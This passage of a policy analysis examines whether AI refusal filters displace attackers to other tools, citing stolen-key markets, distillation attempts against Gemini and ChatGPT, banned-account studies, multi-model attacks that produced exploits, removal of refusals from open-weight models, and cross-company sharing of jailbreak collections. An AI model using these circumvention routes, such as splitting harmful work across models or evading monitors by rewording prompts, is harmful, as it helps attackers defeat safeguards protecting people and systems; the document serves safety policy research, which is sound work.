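In the earlier invented example, where *f* is 60% and *u* is 30%, filtered access adds only 3 percentage points if the model accepts 10% of requests, but 27 points if it accepts 90%. Even a far better model would add nothing if it refused every useful request. So a market in stolen access suggests that commercial models are noticeably better at what the buyers want, and that the models' filters let much of it through.

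Buyers may want stolen keys for reasons other than a model's capability, so the price of the keys is a poor measure of the capability gap. A large open-weight model is free to download but needs expensive hardware, while the bill for a stolen key goes to its owner, so the key may be cheaper to use. Some buyers may live in countries where the company doesn't offer its service. Others may want the convenience of a finished product. One developer used the paid version of a coding tool made by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to write VoidLink, a malware system of more than 88,000 lines, in under a week.

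The forum complaints may also be out of date. Two of the models that Check Point found people installing, versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes, date from 2023, and much better open-weight models were available by early 2026. These people were therefore years behind the best closed models, although the best open-weight models trail them by only a few months. By November, the NCSC was calling open models "capable". That is consistent with a shrinking practical gap, though Check Point and the NCSC may have been looking at different kinds of attacker.

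Even people who could use good open-weight models sometimes prefer a filtered one. The Chinese operators who wrote about American data centres used ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China, so they had to disguise their location. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose an American model. They may have wanted more natural English or been used to ChatGPT.

### Who is missing from the reports

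An AI company can study only the users it catches, which biases any estimate of how many attackers switch to another model after a refusal. For example, a chatbot might refuse 100 attackers, of whom ten give up, 60 switch to an open-weight model at home, and 30 reword their requests and are caught. The company's report would describe only those 30. The company couldn't tell from its records which of the others gave up and which switched, because both groups stopped writing.

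OpenAI only learned that the Takaichi campaign had continued because the user came back for help with paperwork. If the user had not returned, OpenAI would have seen only a refused request and might have counted the case as a success. As AISI notes, nobody can monitor open-weight models on private systems, so switching to one, the most complete form of substitution, is also the hardest to observe.

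Using several models hides part of an operation even when the attacker is caught. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how these attackers use a particular model (Axios, *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*).

A larger sample has the same problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

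That increase doesn't necessarily mean that attackers became more dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also chose these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough detail about what the users had done, which probably favours people who did a lot before Anthropic stopped them. Someone who left after one refusal is unlikely to have produced enough activity to study.

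The study shows that filtered models remain useful for much harmful work. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware, and 80% misused the coding agent Claude Code. Only 6.5% used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network. Filters might explain part of that difference, but attackers may also have needed less help at that stage or never have reached it. The study doesn't follow users after their bans, so it can't show how many opened new accounts, switched models or stopped.

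AI companies may also overlook substitutes that aren't AI, such as hired people who can do the work if a chatbot refuses. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. They used ChatGPT for some of the work, but much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know who was behind it.

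### Few of the targets are AI models

The cases differ in what the attackers were after and in whether a refusal came before a change of tool.

| Activity | Target | Did the attacker switch after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | People | Apparently, though the new tool is unknown |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Computers | No, stayed with ChatGPT and asked for parts |
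| Stop News videos | People | Used another tool, but no refusal reported |
| Phishing plans involving DeepSeek | People | Considered another tool, but no refusal reported |
| Hacking frameworks described by the NCSC | Computers | Not reported |
| Attempts to copy Gemini and ChatGPT | AI models | Not reported |

The last row concerns *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Google found one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google says its systems recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning. *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to an attempt to distil the model behind ChatGPT.

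These attacks on AI models don't test whether a helper's filter protects a target. The attackers sent their requests straight to the model they wanted to copy, and neither company reported that the attackers had used a second AI tool to write those requests. Google also says that during 2025 it did not see direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups and influence operations it tracks. Most of the copying came from private companies and researchers.

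Attackers can also respond to filters with distillation. Google mentions that somebody might copy a coding model to get its abilities without its safeguards, much as researchers did in the experiments with chemistry questions.

None of these reports describes an attacker who asked one AI tool for help attacking another and was refused. Their evidence on switching tools comes from other kinds of harm and may not apply exactly here. A phishing message has to fool a person, who may take days to reply or never reply. A jailbreak attempt gets an answer within seconds, so an attacker with a weaker model can quickly find out what works. Switching would therefore hinder the attacker less than in fraud or propaganda, unless the company running the target model limits the number of attempts.

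### What happens when a filter changes

Better evidence would come from counting abuse across all tools before and after one company made its filter stricter or looser. If the total fell after a filter became stricter, some people must have given up, but if it stayed the same, they probably moved to other tools.

The Stop News operation is a partial comparison. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI exposed it in 2024. OpenAI also saw proportionally fewer requests for images when the operation returned. But by then the operators were making videos with other companies' tools, so they seem to have switched formats rather than cut back on AI. The change also followed exposure and a ban, not a stricter filter, and no similar operation was left alone for comparison.

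A much larger test came at the end of December 2025, when users of X began using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. In January, X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Apps and websites for making such pictures had existed for years, but many people evidently started only once a popular service made it easy.

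This is a good reason to think that filters on mainstream generators prevent a lot of casual abuse. It doesn't show what Grok's users did after the restrictions, since nobody published a comparable count for the other apps. They may have stopped, or some may have formed a habit and looked for a replacement.

When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025, more determined users organised to preserve them. By July, the news site 404 Media had found that people had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban changed where people could get the models, but it couldn't remove copies they had already downloaded. It is unknown how many people kept using them.

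### What research on crime suggests

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades. When a crime becomes harder to commit, some offenders switch to another place, target or method. This is called *displacement*. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures meant to make particular crimes harder. Of 574 observations, 26% showed displacement. In another 27%, crime also fell outside the places or targets that the measure protected. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the two, less crime tended to move to other places than was prevented.

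The 26% is a share of observations, not offenders, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of criminals moved and the rest gave up. Evaluators also usually look for displacement in nearby streets, so they can miss offenders who travel further or take up a different crime. Still, the research is strong evidence that not everyone who is blocked goes elsewhere.

Car theft shows how much a safeguard's effect depends on whether unprotected alternatives remain. West Germany required steering locks on all cars in the early 1960s, and thefts fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older ones. Filters on closed models are closer to the British case, because attackers can still choose models without filters.

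A closer comparison is with *booters*, websites that knock other websites offline for a fee. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the number of attacks before and after police action. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. In December 2018, the FBI made arrests and closed many sites, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Many customers apparently didn't look for another booter straight away, or couldn't find one as good.

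The comparison is weak in one important respect, because nobody can shut down the copies of an open-weight model. The police can close a booter for every customer at once because it runs on its owner's servers, and resellers of stolen access are vulnerable in the same way.

Many burglars and booter customers are opportunists, as many of Grok's users probably were, and a small obstacle can be enough to stop them. Someone who sets out to use one AI model to attack another has already chosen a fairly technical project, and is probably more likely than an opportunist to look for a second tool if the first refuses.

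## What would make different companies' filters work as one defence?

Companies could make their filters work more like one defence by sharing what they learn about attackers and by testing their models together. Neither measure stops an attacker from using an unfiltered model they have already downloaded. The target model then has to withstand the attack without help from the generator's filters, although companies can help each other prepare by sharing the attacks they see.

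### Sharing signals between companies

An attacker who spreads requests over several companies can escape each one's monitor, so companies could pool their records. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A *hash* is a short code computed from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. But changing one word produces a completely different hash, so an attacker who has a language model reword every prompt will avoid a match.

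The main channel for such sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their March 2025 agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as particular attackers, and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum's *Progress Update* gives no figures for how much they shared or whether attacks became less successful. Outside the Forum, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions passing intelligence from the operations it disrupted to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

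Elon Musk's SpaceXAI isn't a member of the Forum, and neither is any startup. An attacker whom all six members recognise can still go to a company that doesn't recognise them. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

Signals about accounts are useless once the attacker uses a downloaded model, because there is no account. But the target still receives the jailbreak or misleading picture, whichever tool made it, so if one company records a new attack, the others can train their models against it. Attack records are probably the most valuable thing for companies to share, and they usually need no personal information. However, companies would have to share the attack itself rather than a hash, and a leaked collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers.

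Sharing account data might also weaken future open-weight models. Developers who use distillation to copy closed models often spread their requests over many accounts at several companies. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told Congress that attackers of all kinds can use such a copy if its developer releases it openly (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also said that such copying had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12 to 18 months to four to six months. However, the Forum's members have a commercial interest in stopping copying, and Chinese developers would have caught up to some extent without it, so it's uncertain how many months better sharing would gain.

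### False accusations and privacy

Suppose 10 million people use a service and 1 in 10,000 is an attacker. A monitor that catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users would flag 800 attackers and about 10,000 honest people. If other companies automatically banned everyone on that list, those honest people would lose access to several services because of one company's mistake.

Sharing could reduce mistakes if companies banned only the users whom both of their monitors flagged. If all these people used two services with equally good monitors, this rule would catch 640 attackers and ban about 10 honest users. This assumes that the monitors make independent mistakes, but a security professional does similar work on both services, and both monitors are likely to flag it.

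Sharing reports of suspected attackers could cut off innocent users. If a company whose model blocked requests from Hugging Face's break-in investigators had also reported them to other companies as attackers, the investigators could have lost access to every commercial model during the emergency. Stolen keys cause a similar problem, because the suspicious requests appear under the key owner's name.

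British banks have long faced this trade-off when sharing records of suspected fraudsters through a body called Cifas. Cifas requires members to have solid evidence before filing a record, and it lets people challenge records about them. Even so, the Financial Ombudsman Service has sometimes ordered banks to remove records they should not have filed. AI companies would need similar rules, including a way for customers to learn which company reported them.

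Privacy makes such rules harder to write. A person's prompts may include medical details or an employer's secrets, and another company can't judge an accusation well without seeing some of those prompts. Hashing customers' email addresses doesn't fully solve the privacy problem, because any company that already has an address can compute its hash and recognise the customer, which is the purpose of sharing it. European data protection law generally treats hashed addresses as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for sharing them.

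### What competition law allows

Competing companies can break antitrust law by exchanging the wrong information or agreeing whom to serve. Lawfare points out that the prospect of enforcement can deter cautious companies from working together on safety. In late 2024 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and by August 2026 they had issued no guidance on AI security. A company can ask for an official opinion, but this often takes months, while a new jailbreak can spread in days.

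The law doesn't prevent all sharing, since the Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks under rules designed to comply with it. But according to Just Security, Meserole testified that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify copying, and had not discussed how to counter it.

Something similar happened with ordinary cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about threats for legitimate purposes. Some uncertainty remained, partly because a statement by federal agencies doesn't prevent private lawsuits, so Congress passed an explicit exemption in 2015. That exemption doesn't cover the new risks from AI models.

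The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would create a comparable exemption for AI. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance in good faith to address certain serious risks. If sued, companies would have to prove that addressing those risks was their only purpose. Recipients of information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it.

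The bill would help filters work together only in limited ways. It covers threats such as weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, so an ordinary fraud with a cloned voice would rarely qualify. It doesn't permit boycotts, so companies could probably warn each other about a customer, but an agreement to refuse that customer might not be protected. The exemption applies only to antitrust law, so privacy law would still restrict what companies share.

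The bill containing this proposal also includes a more controversial one, which would protect agreements to delay the release or development of AI models if the companies notify the Department of Justice first. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

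In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and one warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. These objections are much weaker against sharing a list of jailbreaks, which doesn't reduce what anyone sells, so a bill limited to sharing would probably meet less resistance. The Just Security article, whose writers helped shape the current bill, argues that guidance alone would not be enough.

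### Rules at the sites that host models

Most people get open-weight models from a few large sites, above all Hugging Face. These sites can remove a model, require users to identify themselves before downloading it, or leave it out of search results. Versions with refusals removed are now easy to find. Hugging Face already hosted such versions of the open models that Kaunismaa and colleagues studied, so they didn't need to remove the refusals themselves.

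Model-hosting sites sometimes restrict what they host. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board. Civitai went much further by banning image models of real people, but users moved thousands of the banned models to Hugging Face. Attackers can switch between hosting sites much as they switch between generators, so one site's rule has little effect if another large site accepts the same files.

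Enforcement is also difficult. A site can compare hashes to block exact copies of a file it has removed, but a tiny change to the weights defeats this. The site would have to run each new upload to find out whether it refuses harmful requests, which would be expensive for a site with more than two million models. Even a perfect check would leave the official version available, and a moderately skilled person can remove its refusals at home.

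Restrictions would probably discourage people who want a ready-made tool and don't know how to build one. They would also hinder researchers. Panfilov and colleagues could measure how attacking skill grows with ability only because they had models that didn't refuse. Requiring approval before download would let some of this research continue, but it would cause delays and exclude people without an institution behind them. Hosts can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, so rules are most useful when a model is new and few people have it.

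### Testing a new model with those already available

Companies normally test a new model alone, so they can miss harm that requires two models. Jones and colleagues propose that testers combine each new model with the models an attacker could already use. They also recommend repeating these tests for as long as the model remains available, because each new release by anyone creates new combinations.

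Testers have to choose which combinations of models to test, because the number grows quickly. Twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a twenty-first adds 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. Testing only the strongest models could mislead them. In the hacking experiment by Jones and colleagues, Mixtral and the small Claude 3 Haiku each completed at most 11% of the tasks alone, but 18% together. The benefit of combining models also depends on the task. When the researchers tried to turn simulated social media users against a politician, combining models improved results by 5% for one user and by 33% when the same messages had to persuade two.

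A few such tests already take place. When Trajectory Labs tested Claude Fable 5.1, its testers got a complete exploit only when they also used a weaker model. Anthropic would not have learned this from testing Fable alone. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but the International Center for Law & Economics notes that they included only publicly available models. It cites concern that antitrust law discourages joint work on unreleased ones. The two companies also tested each model separately, not in combination.

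A government institute could avoid part of the legal problem, because several companies can give it their models without showing them to each other. Some American developers already have voluntary arrangements of this kind with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A recent executive order also calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before companies release frontier models, which would allow time for a few combined tests. The companies may also organise something themselves. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed creating a standards body, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated testing and auditing.

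If a test finds a dangerous combination of a closed model and an open one, only the closed model's developer can still act. It could restrict the help its model gives with the harmless half of the task, but ordinary users would lose that help too. Testing before an open-weight release is more valuable, because the open model's developer can still withhold the weights.

### Strengthening the target

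The company that runs the target model can defend it without knowing which tool an attacker used. It can train the model on new attacks, check inputs and answers with classifiers, and suspend accounts that repeatedly attempt attacks. The differences between targets in Hagendorff and colleagues' study suggest that such defences can have a large effect.

In the earlier invented example, material from an unfiltered model works on the target 30% of the time. Suppose the target's company suspends accounts after three tries and adds a filter that stops half of these successes. If tries are independent, the filter lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in three tries from 66% to 39%. With 20 tries, the chance would be 96% even with the filter, so the limit matters as much as the filter, though attackers with many accounts can partly escape it. Making a commercial helper stricter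 would change none of these figures, because the attacker isn't using one.

These protections cost money, block some honest users, and do little for the many businesses that keep using older models. Open-weight targets are even more exposed, because an attacker can practise on a private copy without any limit on tries, then use whatever worked against a business that runs the same model.

### Should each release be judged by the risk it adds?

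People have long disagreed about whether developers should release open-weight models at all. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and their co-authors argued in papers from 2023 and 2024 that a release should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. If releases were judged by total risk, a model could be banned for explaining something already available in libraries. They also stress that open models let outsiders study how models work and reduce the power of a few companies. Open models help defenders too, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it.

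Jones and colleagues argue that judging models individually misses much of the risk, because a new model can change what existing ones are useful for. Kaunismaa and colleagues provide supporting evidence that answers from a closed model with strong safeguards can make an open model more dangerous.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Let *R*(*M*) be the success rate of an attacker who can use any of the models in the set *M*. The risk that a new model *m* adds is then

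*R*(*M* with *m*) − *R*(*M*).

This is the marginal risk, and it includes combinations if the person calculating it assumes the attacker can combine models. Evaluators undercount the risk when they test *m* alone and compare the result with other models tested alone.

The results for code with a deliberate security hole, where Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded 43% of the time, show how much this can matter. The risk each one adds depends on which came out first:

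| Order of release | Added by Llama | Added by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Llama first | 3 points | 40 points |
| Claude first | 43 points | 0 points |

Neither developer is obviously responsible for the 40 points that arise only from the combination. A method from game theory, which averages each model's contribution over the two orders in which they could be added, would assign 23 points to Llama and 20 to Claude. So the reply counts as much against releasing a powerful closed model into a world that already has unfiltered ones as it does against releasing open models.

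Marginal risk has another weakness, which doesn't depend on combinations. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds less than 3 points of risk, and ten developers each add 2. Every release passes, and the total rises by 20 points. A government that sets the rule for all ten is deciding about the whole 20, even though blocking the tenth release alone would prevent only 2.

The calculation uses the models available on the day of release, and later models can make it wrong. When that happens, a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one, so developers of open-weight models should leave a larger margin for combinations that don't exist yet. The size of that margin is a guess, and too large a margin would block models with certain benefits to prevent harms that may never occur. Jones and colleagues want decisions to weigh benefits and risks together, and don't call for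 a ban on open models.

### What the law requires

No law among the four most relevant to frontier developers clearly requires a test of whether one company's model can help attack another's.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and open-weight models with systemic risk aren't exempt. The Act doesn't specifically mention testing models in combination, but its voluntary code of practice lists access to other AI models, interactions with them and the removal of safeguards as possible sources of risk. A company that follows the code should therefore consider combinations, though it can choose which ones to test.

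California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, these are risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most attacks on a chatbot or an identity check would do far less harm than that.

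Two exclusions in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) bear on the dispute about added risk. The first excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model didn't materially contribute. By implication, the harm counts if the model did materially contribute, as a strong model that wrote the difficult half of an attack might well have done. The second excludes information that is publicly available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that its model adds no risk because a library has the same information, but not because a rival's chatbot provides it. This partly prevents the gradual rise in risk described above, because each developer has to count information that earlier models already provide.

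New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they test whether combining a model with other software could increase the risk of severe harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and it now mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors check only whether a company follows its own framework, they will examine such combinations only where the framework mentions them.

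Incident reports won't automatically connect companies' filters either. According to slides from the Frontier Model Forum, these reports typically go one way, from a company to an authority, after the event. Another developer learns of the attack only if the authority or the company passes on the details.

These laws also hardly apply to the people who remove refusals. California's framework duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.
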